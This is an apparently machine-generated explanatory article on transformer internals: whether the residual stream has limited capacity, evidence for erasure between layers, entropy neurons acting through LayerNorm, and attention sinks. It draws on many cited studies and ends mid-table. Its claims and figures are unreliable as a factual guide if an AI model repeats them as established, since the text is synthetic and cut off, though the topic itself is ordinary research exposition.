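# Entropy Neurons, Attention Sinks and the Limited Capacity of the Residual Stream

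## The residual stream's limited capacity and the case that models erase from it

The residual stream is the running sum through which the parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, pass information to one another. The network keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at each position in a text, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The vector's length is fixed, from a few hundred numbers in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one, while the units that write to it can outnumber its entries a hundred to one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the individual parts of a trained network compute, have therefore asked how models handle the shortage of space, if there is one. An early proposal is that some parts erase what earlier parts wrote. Entropy neurons and attention sinks, two mechanisms inside language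 models, suggest ways to work within the limited space without erasing.

### How the parts of a transformer share the stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The embedding starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, layer $\ell$ computes

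$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Nothing here overwrites anything. The stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the output of every head and neuron so far.

A neuron has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, each the same length as the residual stream vector. It takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and applies an activation function that maps most negative values to about zero. It then multiplies its output weights by the result and adds them to the stream. Researchers say that the neuron reads from the direction of its input weights and writes to the direction of its output weights.

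Attention heads move information between positions. For a destination position $d$, a head computes a query $q_d$ from the stream there, and a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$ from the stream at every position $s$ up to $d$. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the rest in a form equivalent to

$$A_{ds} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_d \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad o_d = W_O \sum_s A_{ds}\, v_s,$$

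where $d_h$ is the head's internal width, $W_O$ its output matrix and $o_d$ the vector it adds to the stream. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so the attention weights are positive and sum to one. A head has no setting for attending to nothing.

Each component reads a copy of the residual stream that has been normalised to a standard size. LayerNorm does this by subtracting the vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation (RMSNorm, the usual choice in newer models, does not subtract the mean). Doubling the whole stream therefore doesn't change what the next component receives, but a large addition in one direction shrinks everything else in the normalised copy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the purely additive picture as an approximation because it leaves out normalisation.

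After the last layer, the model applies a final LayerNorm and then the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final stream is a sum, researchers can also apply the unembedding to one component's output alone to measure how much that component raised or lowered each logit. This method, called direct logit attribution, takes little compute, but it assumes that whatever the component wrote is still in the stream at the end.

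### The capacity argument

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, argued that the residual stream's dimensions should be in very high demand. They likened these dimensions to memory or bandwidth, because whatever a component adds stays in its subspace unless another layer actively deletes it. Components can avoid interfering with one another by using different subspaces, and a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. But one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons below therefore outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1 (25 × 4), and they send information to about as many neurons above. A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, so most of those neurons have to write in overlapping directions,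 an arrangement called superposition. As a result, a component reading one signal picks up traces of others.

The count led to the memory management hypothesis that, perhaps because dimensions are in high demand, some neurons and heads clear them by reading what an earlier component wrote and adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues had seen only "hints" of this: neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and heads that attend mainly to their own position and reverse much of what they read there. They also noted that such components might delete information only in some contexts. A conditional deletion could just as well be a step in a computation as a way of making room.

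It is unclear how scarce space in the residual stream is. Elhage and colleagues themselves found that in models with wide streams, the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other layers. Counting neurons also overstates demand, since an inactive neuron writes little or nothing, depending on the activation function. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found early layers in the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, where more than 70 percent of neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with a 768-dimensional stream, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and found that it used about a quarter of the stream's width, the same quarter at every depth. Two artificially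 installed components could pass a signal along a random direction that nothing else in the model was oriented to read. This model's stream does not appear to be at capacity, but one small model is weak evidence about large ones.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

The worked case of erasure comes from Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, a paper they revised in 2024. They define erasure as a sequence: a component writes to the stream, later components read what it wrote, and then an erasing component reads it too and writes out the negative. To track how much of a vector $\mathbf{b}$ is present in another vector $\mathbf{a}$, they use the projection ratio

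$$\mathrm{PR}(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert^2}.$$

If $\mathbf{b}$ is a head's output and $\mathbf{a}$ is the residual stream at some later point, a ratio of 1 means the output is fully present and 0 means it is gone. If $\mathbf{a}$ is instead another component's output, a negative ratio means that component opposes the head's output.

Janiak and colleagues applied this to GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream, on 300 samples of its training data. Head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) stood out. Its output stayed in the stream at a ratio near 1 through the end of layer 1, and then the attention heads of layer 2 removed nearly all of it. Six of that layer's eight heads consistently wrote against L0H2, together removing a median of 90.7 percent of its output. The middle half of cases ranged from 70 to 113 percent, so the heads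 quite often wrote more than was needed to cancel the output.

Two vectors can oppose each other without either causing the other, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from what the erasing heads read when computing their values, and left the rest of the stream unchanged. This raised the fraction of the output remaining after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91, which is good evidence that the heads respond to L0H2's output and cancel it.

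It is weaker evidence for memory management. Janiak and colleagues did not identify which components used L0H2's output before it was removed, or test whether anything later wrote to the cleared directions. They also studied only one head in one small model, a limitation they acknowledge.

Janiak and colleagues were more interested in how erasure affects direct logit attribution. If later heads erase a head's output, applying the unembedding to that output attributes to the head an effect it never had. Across 30 training samples, the effects that the method assigned to L0H2 and to the erasing heads correlated at −0.702, and the fitted slope implied that the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution. They then built four prompts to exploit this error. In one, the model correctly predicts that an object in a cupboard is on the "bottom" rather than the "top", and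 direct logit attribution assigns L0H2 an effect in favour of "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times, this attribution hardly changed, which means the head was not helping to work out the answer. The same replacement severely changed the attributions of the four other heads they tried. The L0H2 result also raises a small puzzle for the capacity reading, because an output that barely varies with the input, at least along these directions, carries little information there, and clearing it would not free much capacity.

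### Signs of erasure in larger models

Elhage and colleagues' first hint is easy to check at scale because the check needs only a model's weights. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way (+1), at right angles (0) or in opposite directions (−1). In two GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, a small open research model, Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all the neurons that fire most often write in close to the opposite direction from the one they read, though the cosine goes no lower than about −0.8. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. A neuron that fires on almost every input and subtracts what it reads is roughly what unconditional clearing would look like. But Gurnee and colleagues did not conclude that these neurons clear the residual stream, and they listed the pattern among results they did not fully understand.

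Voita and colleagues found more targeted removal in OPT. Many of its early neurons activate only for one token or a few variants of it, and more than 80 percent of these token detectors suppress the token that triggers them. A detector for "weather", for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly removes the current token's identity rather than just letting later additions obscure it. Their method projects each neuron's output onto the vocabulary, so it shows that the output would lower the token's logit if it reached the end of the model. The model might suppress the token to free room, or because the word just read is usually a poor guess for the next one.

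The case for erasure is less clear in newer models, whose MLPs are usually gated. Each gated neuron multiplies a linear reading of the stream by the value of a gate, which has its own input weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared weights in 12 such models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In the early-middle layers, most neurons that write along a direction they read reinforce it. Neurons that oppose what they read appear mainly in the last few layers, whereas in GPT-2 they appear early. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late ones remove attributes the next-token prediction does not need, which would sharpen the prediction rather than save space.

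Activations suggest a different picture from weights. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared each layer's contribution with the stream it was added to, in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. The values were briefly positive, then negative through much of the first half of the network, where layers wrote against the existing stream. Around the middle they turned sharply positive, and later layers strengthened what was there. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found the same sequence in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the switch nearly always between 55 and 75 percent of the way through the layers. Csordás and colleagues point out that this measure misses new content a layer writes while erasing, and that superposition makes it harder to interpret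 a negative value as deletion.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim about large models, that adjacent layers undo each other's work. Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged near −0.2 in five of seven model families. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the effect. In OLMo 7B, it appeared about a fifth of the way through training. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer's contribution oppose it more strongly.

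They considered freed capacity as an explanation but saw a problem with it. If a model deletes information to make room, several layers should use that information first. Here the reversal comes mostly in the next layer, so only one layer can use the information. They propose instead that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next, having gathered context, would remove "hundred" and "thousand". They say they did not test this.

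A month later Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, traced much of the effect to the standard gate functions, which dip slightly below zero, so a closed gate still passes a small negative multiple of whatever the neuron reads. A neuron that reinforces a direction when its gate is open therefore subtracts a little of it when the gate is closed, and in the ten gated models they examined, 62 to 83 percent of gates were closed at any given token. Summed over thousands of neurons, the leak shrinks nearly everything the MLP reads, on average. The next MLP damped the previous layer's output slightly more when that output came from a different token, so the leak does not single out the previous layer. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate, the cosine between neighbours went from −0.184 to +0.021, compared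 with −0.170 in a control run, although the altered model also predicted text somewhat worse.

So opposition between layers is weak evidence of targeted erasure in gated models. The leak might also produce part of the negative phase that Csordás and Hu found, since Llama and Qwen have gated MLPs, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not measure opposition to the whole stream. Their results also do not rule out a benefit to capacity. A general leak makes older content fade relative to newer content, which could leave more room even though nothing selects what fades.

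Across 18 models, Oskin found that contributions pushing against the predicted token's logit came to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. This cancellation at the output is not by itself erasure, because components can push a logit in opposite directions without one having read the other. In Oskin's account, the bottom two layers of the 12-layer model come closer to erasure. They remove the input token from the directions that correspond to vocabulary tokens, which the unembedding reads, and a write made before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction by the end. But the token's identity survives in other directions, so this is closer to moving the information than deleting it.

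### Coping without erasing

Relocation suggests a broader version of the capacity view. A component could write to directions that a given later component does not read, which keeps that later component's input clean without freeing space in the stream. Entropy neurons resemble this strategy, since they write mostly to directions that the unembedding barely reads. A component could also write almost nothing when it has nothing to contribute, much as heads can attend to certain tokens, called attention sinks, while adding almost nothing to the stream.

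This extension is an interpretation. Elhage and colleagues hypothesized about deletion, and Gurnee and colleagues, who discovered both mechanisms, gave other reasons for them. They proposed that entropy neurons adjust how uncertain the model is about the next token, and that attending to the first token effectively turns a head off. Neither explanation depends on the residual stream having limited capacity.

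## The case that entropy neurons control confidence

A language model's confidence shows in how it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures that spread. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Entropy neurons are a few late-layer neurons that change the entropy with little effect on the ranking of the tokens. Researchers noticed them before anyone knew what they did.

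### From regularizers to entropy neurons

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) built a tool that draws GPT-2's computation as a graph and used it to find neurons that activated every time the model ran. They called these "regularization neurons" and suggested that the neurons act as regularizers, adding a roughly constant vector to the residual stream. They did not connect these neurons to entropy.

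Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons independently, by looking at weights. Their models were trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, so they expected a neuron that kept large weights to be important. They looked at GPT2-medium-a, one of five copies of GPT-2 Medium that started from different random weights. Most of the neurons with the largest weights were uninteresting and mainly responded to the beginning of the text. The neuron with the 15th largest weights was L23.945, neuron 945 in the last layer, and it had the lowest logit variance of any neuron in the model. Logit variance is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the effects that direct logit attribution assigns to a neuron's output weights. When it is near zero, the neuron adds about the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels any amount that all logits share. Training had therefore kept large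 weights on a neuron that could influence only the logits, even though its direct effect on their relative values was very small.

Gurnee and colleagues hypothesized that L23.945 works through the final LayerNorm, with an effect like raising the temperature, the number that divides all logits before the softmax. To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at various values and did the same for 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. As L23.945's activation rose, the number by which LayerNorm divides the residual stream rose sharply and so did the entropy, while the correct next token mostly kept its rank. L22.2882, a neuron one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886) and on average lowered both the divisor and the entropy. A copy of GPT-2 Small had an even more pronounced pair.

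They interpreted this cautiously, because forcing a neuron to a chosen value shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text. In some cases, raising L23.945's activation even lowered the entropy, which they took as a sign that the true mechanism might be more complicated.

### How a larger vector flattens the prediction

The basic mechanism follows from the formula for LayerNorm. Split the final residual stream vector into a part $r$ that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ reads and a part $n$, at right angles to $r$, that it maps to zero. Ignore LayerNorm's centring, the small constant in its denominator and its learned offset. LayerNorm then divides the whole vector by its length, up to a fixed factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for a stream with $d$ dimensions, and the logits are

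$$W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r+n) = \frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_U r}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}}.$$

The part $n$ now appears only in the denominator, so a larger $n$ shrinks every logit by the same factor without changing their order.

Suppose $\lVert r\rVert = 3$ and three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0 when $\lVert n\rVert = 0$. Raising $\lVert n\rVert$ to 4 increases the length of the whole vector from 3 to 5, which multiplies the logits by 0.6 to give 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The top token stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.87 to 0.72 and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

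A neuron's effect on confidence depends on the length of $n$ after the neuron has written to it. If a neuron adds $a\,w$, where $w$ is its output vector and $a$ its activation, then $\lVert n\rVert^2$ changes by $2a\,(n\cdot w) + a^2\lVert w\rVert^2$. This change is negative when $n$ already points away from $w$ and the addition is small enough. A neuron can therefore raise confidence by shortening $n$, which fits L22.2882's effect. This might also explain why L23.945 sometimes lowered the entropy, though Gurnee and colleagues did not test that.

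### The effective null space

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for directions like $n$ in a real unembedding matrix. They used singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a unit vector along it. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to near zero around the 755th of 768, so about a dozen directions barely change the logits and form the effective null space. The shape of the matrix doesn't force this, because it maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits and could give every direction some effect. The six entropy neurons the researchers identified in this model write almost exclusively into the effective null space.

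For any neuron $i$ with output weights $w_i$, they measured the fraction of its length that lies in the null space,

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_i\rVert}{\lVert w_i\rVert},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the directions with the smallest singular values (12 of them for GPT-2 Small). They then tested how much of each neuron's effect depends on LayerNorm. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average, a procedure called mean ablation, and measured how much the model's loss changed at each token, up or down. Loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. This is the total effect. They repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, which gives the direct effect. One minus the ratio of direct to total effect is the share that passes through LayerNorm.

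Over 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects differed substantially for the six entropy neurons but did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Neurons with a larger $\rho$ had more of their effect pass through LayerNorm.

Direct logit attribution misses this route because it treats LayerNorm's divisor as fixed, so it scores the real effect of entropy neurons at close to zero. Erasure can cause the opposite error, where the method attributes to a component an effect it does not have.

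Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, but its strength varied. LayerNorm accounted for about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia and Gemma models, where most of the effect reaches the logits directly. For the Pythia and Gemma models, the formula above is therefore at best a partial description of what these neurons do.

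### Hedging on ordinary and repeated text

Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether models use these neurons on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues examined one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small, L11.2378, by capping its activation at its average. The cap slightly lowered the loss where the model had been right and raised it where the model had been confidently wrong. The neuron therefore normally acts as a hedge, slightly raising the loss on good predictions and reducing large losses on bad ones. In one example, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation lowers the loss.

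Stolfo and colleagues' most detailed case is induction, in which a model continues a repeated passage by copying from its earlier appearance. Attention heads called induction heads do the copying by attending to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. The researchers ran GPT-2 Small on 100 tokens of text followed by a second copy of the same tokens. The model's loss and entropy both fell during the second copy, as expected, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Capping L11.2378 at its average activation from the first copy cut the entropy during the second by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been making the model's predictions much less confident. Capping two of the other entropy neurons raised the entropy slightly, so they don't all have the same effect.

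The effect was weaker on natural text, where long verbatim repeats are unusual. In 1,000 web passages that each contained a repeated run of six tokens, capping the same neuron lowered the entropy by up to 20 percent. Induction heads seem to activate the neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues effectively switched off the main induction head by making it attend only to the first token, L11.2378's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a general signal that copying is under way, and little to which token the head is copying.

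Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, looked for the same link in models answering questions from documents in the prompt. Averaging out the five strongest induction heads lowered the activity of the entropy neurons in all three models they tested. Averaging out 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while doing the same to 50 random neurons from the same layer made almost no difference. The induction heads thus lower entropy by supporting the correct answer, but also raise it by exciting the entropy neurons. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this is one reason entropy is a poor signal of whether such answers are correct.

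Entropy neurons are only part of how models set their confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to be useful assistants, which is known to change confidence. The entropy neurons were largely the same before and after, with very similar weights, which suggests that they do not account for the change. However, this was a comparison of weights, so the same neurons could still activate differently after the extra training.

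### What happens without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by changing LayerNorm's divisor, they should stop working in a model without that divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made this test possible by removing LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models. They fixed the divisor at its average value, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model a little further after each change so that it could adjust. The resulting models predict text nearly as well as the originals. For comparison, the researchers gave other copies of the same models equal extra training with LayerNorm left in place.

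In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons lowered the entropy by over 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. The effect was similar but smaller in the copy that kept LayerNorm. In the model without LayerNorm, the ablation changed neither entropy nor loss, even though the three neurons kept their large weights and still wrote mainly into the null space.

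Some of this follows from the algebra, because a vector that the unembedding maps to zero cannot change the output when the divisor is fixed. But the neurons also write outside the null space, and the experiment shows that this part of their output has no measurable effect on these averages. The experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, but it does not establish the mechanism in Pythia or Gemma, where Stolfo and colleagues found large direct effects. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller GPT-2 models.

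The models without LayerNorm were overconfident, as one would expect if their entropy neurons no longer worked. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell by about 12 percent, from 2.86 to 2.53, compared with 3 percent from ablating the three neurons. In the copy of GPT-2 Small that kept LayerNorm, ablating the top three neurons lowered entropy to the level of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 2 percent. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the loss of these neurons does not fully explain the overconfidence.

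They also measured the error of direct logit attribution for each attention head in GPT-2 Small. They compared the method's estimate with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and let LayerNorm adjust. The average error was 49 percent of the average true effect, and it fell to zero in the model without LayerNorm. Any component that changes the length of the stream vector can cause this error, and entropy neurons are an extreme case.

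### Conflicts between context and stored knowledge

Since induction heads copy from the context and entropy neurons make the copying less confident, the neurons might also affect whether a model follows a prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025). One such prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy, then repeats the sentence with the country left blank. The model can repeat the context ("Italy"), use stored knowledge ("France") or give some other answer. They then ablated the entropy neurons in the last layer (12 of 8,192 neurons in Phi-1.5) and counted how often the type of answer changed.

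It changed in 0.1 to 1 percent of cases, depending on the model. This was still more than for most random sets of neurons of the same size, and Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. For each original type of answer, the table gives the percentage that switched to the context's answer, with the average for random sets in brackets.

| Model | From stored knowledge to context | From another answer to context |
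|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) |

In four of the five models, most of the shift towards the context came from cases where the model had given neither expected answer before the ablation. The ablation clearly moved answers from stored knowledge to the context only in Mistral-7B. The results therefore support a small effect on copying, but are weaker evidence about how models choose between stored knowledge and the context.

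It is also hard to attribute even this effect to the LayerNorm mechanism, because the models in this experiment always output the most probable token, and shrinking all logits by the same factor cannot change which token that is. The switches must come from something the simple formula leaves out, such as the small part of each neuron's output that does affect the logits directly through the unembedding, or LayerNorm's learned offset in the models that have one. The neurons in Llama-3-8B also had smaller output weights than the others in their layer, unlike the large-weight neurons that first drew attention in GPT-2.

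### Whether the null space saves capacity

There is good evidence that some late neurons adjust confidence through LayerNorm, at least in GPT-2 and LLaMA2. None of these experiments measured the capacity of the residual stream, so any link between that capacity and these neurons has to be inferred from the mechanism.

The mechanism appears to reduce the model's capacity. If the unembedding barely uses 12 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the model loses about 1.6 percent of the directions in which it could raise some tokens' scores relative to others. Stolfo and colleagues found it striking that training would preserve such a limit on what the model can express. The exact share depends on the cutoff for counting a dimension as barely used. Tighidet and colleagues counted 40 dimensions in the same model, or 5.2 percent, and about 2.3 percent in the four larger models they studied.

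Entropy neurons are also poorly placed to protect communication between layers. A neuron in the last layer writes its output after all the other layers have run, so only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding receive it, and there are no later heads or neurons to protect from interference. L22.2882 has one layer after it, but the large vector it writes could harm that layer by changing the scale of everything else in the layer's normalised input.

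One can reply that the null space at least keeps a control signal from disturbing the token scores. A neuron has to write in some direction to change the length of the stream vector, and writing outside the null space would also favour some tokens over others. Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence more directly by moving the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency. These neurons change the model's preferences among tokens along with its confidence, while an entropy neuron can change confidence with almost no effect on those preferences. This fits the broader version of the capacity view.

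The reply does not explain why the null space has so many dimensions, when a single direction would be enough to control a vector's length. Some of the other directions seem to have different uses, or none that researchers have identified. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the stream into many candidate features, and found several that lie in the null space. Removing some of them changed the entropy much more than removing random features did, but removing others had almost no effect. Nicola Cancedda has linked directions of this kind to attention sinks.

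The null space may also be a side effect of how a model is trained. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, which randomly sets some entries of the stream to zero during training. They reasoned that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which would leave the unembedding with directions it does not need. The unembedding of the version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest. If that explanation holds more generally, training leaves some directions nearly unread for reasons unrelated to scarce space, and entropy neurons use them.

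## The case that attention sinks let heads do nothing

An MLP neuron adds nothing to the residual stream when it is inactive, but an attention head's weights always sum to one. If a head responds to apostrophes and a sentence has none, the head still has to attend to some tokens, and it adds their values to the stream. When heads have nothing relevant to attend to, many put most of their attention on a single token, usually the first, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and a common explanation is that it lets a head do almost nothing.

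### Why language models need their first tokens

Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov described the pattern as "null attention" in 2019, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), by Xiao, Tian and colleagues, who wanted to run language models on very long texts. A model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has read, and an obvious way to limit this store is to keep only the most recent ones. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needs some tokens at the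 start of the store, but it hardly matters which ones.

Xiao and colleagues trace the collapse to the softmax. In Llama-2-7B, heads above the bottom two layers attend heavily to the first token. If a head gives that token 95 percent of its attention, deleting the token multiplies every other weight by 20, and a head that had been adding little may now add a large output. The first tokens work well as sinks because every later position can attend to them.

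The experiment shows that models depend on sinks, but not that heads use them to do nothing. Removing a token that supplied a useful constant vector could cause a similar collapse. Distinguishing the two explanations requires looking at what a head writes to the residual stream when it attends to the sink.

### How a head switches off

Gurnee and colleagues studied this in GPT2-medium-a, where the sink is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker placed before the text. Because BOS comes first, the residual stream at BOS doesn't depend on the text that follows, so a head that attends only to BOS writes the same vector for every prompt. For the median head, this vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

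Suppose a head gives BOS a share $a$ of its attention, its output from BOS has length $b$, and its output from any other token has length at most $m$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert o_d \rVert \le a\,b + (1-a)\,m.$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = m/19.4$, the right-hand side is $0.049m + 0.050m$, or about $0.10m$. The head writes at most about 10 percent of what it could write by attending fully to one ordinary token. About half of that comes from the 5 percent of attention that still reaches ordinary tokens. The calculation uses the average output in place of the maximum, so a token with an unusually large value could raise the total.

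Small sink values are common in other models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, collects reports of them in BERT, vision transformers, Llama and OLMo. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested whether such small values matter by setting the first token's value vector to zero in two language models. Zeroing it in every head caused a negligible drop in performance, and zeroing it only in heads that gave the first token more than 75 percent of their attention left performance about the same or slightly better.

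A head also needs some way to decide when to switch off. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that certain neurons, which they call attention deactivation neurons, control this by writing a direction that raises the head's score for BOS. For a neuron with output weights $w_{\mathrm{out}}$, scaled to length one, they computed

$$h = w_{\mathrm{out}}^{\top} W_Q^{\top} k_{\mathrm{BOS}},$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces the head's queries and $k_{\mathrm{BOS}}$ is the key at BOS. A positive score means that activating the neuron should draw the head's attention towards BOS, and a negative score means the opposite.

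The highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for head 0 of layer 5 (L5.H0) was L4.3594. They tested it by deleting its contribution to that head's input, one position at a time, while leaving the input of every other component unchanged. Where the neuron had been active, the deletion reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of its output. This means that L4.3594, when active, helps suppress L5.H0's output. They give five more examples of neurons that turn heads off or on.

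Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. Among the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe had the largest value vector and BOS the smallest, so the head makes a large update when it attends to an apostrophe and a very small one when it attends to BOS.

### A task that requires a sink

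Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax transformer cannot solve one simple task without sinks, so for that task they are not just one of several solutions that training could have found. Each sequence begins with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random later position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero. Each token is a vector of at least five numbers. Three of them mark the token as BOS, trigger or ordinary, and the rest hold random content, except in BOS, which has none.

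The theorem concerns models with a single layer of softmax attention. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error threshold such that every such model with error below it puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on BOS at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof assumes that an accurate model instead leaves a fixed share of attention on ordinary tokens at positions where it should output zero. The model must then give those tokens values close to zero, but it uses the same values at the trigger, where it has to output an average of the tokens' content. If two of these tokens differ in one content number and each is placed before the same trigger, the correct averages differ by half the difference between the tokens. But the model's two outputs can differ noticeably only along the direction of the trigger's own value. Since there are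 at least two content numbers, the tokens can be chosen so that a change along this direction cannot match the required difference, and the model must get at least one of the averages wrong.

ReLU attention does not need a sink because its weights need not sum to one. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of positions. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU head with positive scores only at the trigger, so its weights and output are exactly zero everywhere else. Trained models behaved as predicted: softmax heads gave BOS nearly all their attention at non-trigger positions, while ReLU heads solved the task and gave BOS almost none.

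For deeper models, the result guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head barely attended to BOS while others had strong sinks. The theorem also assumes that the output should be zero for most positions. It shows that softmax attention needs a sink to produce those zeros, but not how often heads in real models need to produce them.

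### An explicit off switch

If heads use sinks because they lack an off switch, giving them one should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did this by adding a gate to each head:

$$o_d = W_O\left[\Big(\sum_s A_{ds} v_s\Big) \odot \sigma(W_\theta x_d)\right].$$

Here $x_d$ is the normalised stream at the destination, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which gives numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head writes almost nothing, no matter where it attends.

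Researchers trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates, each on 400 billion tokens, and measured the average share of attention that went to the first token.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
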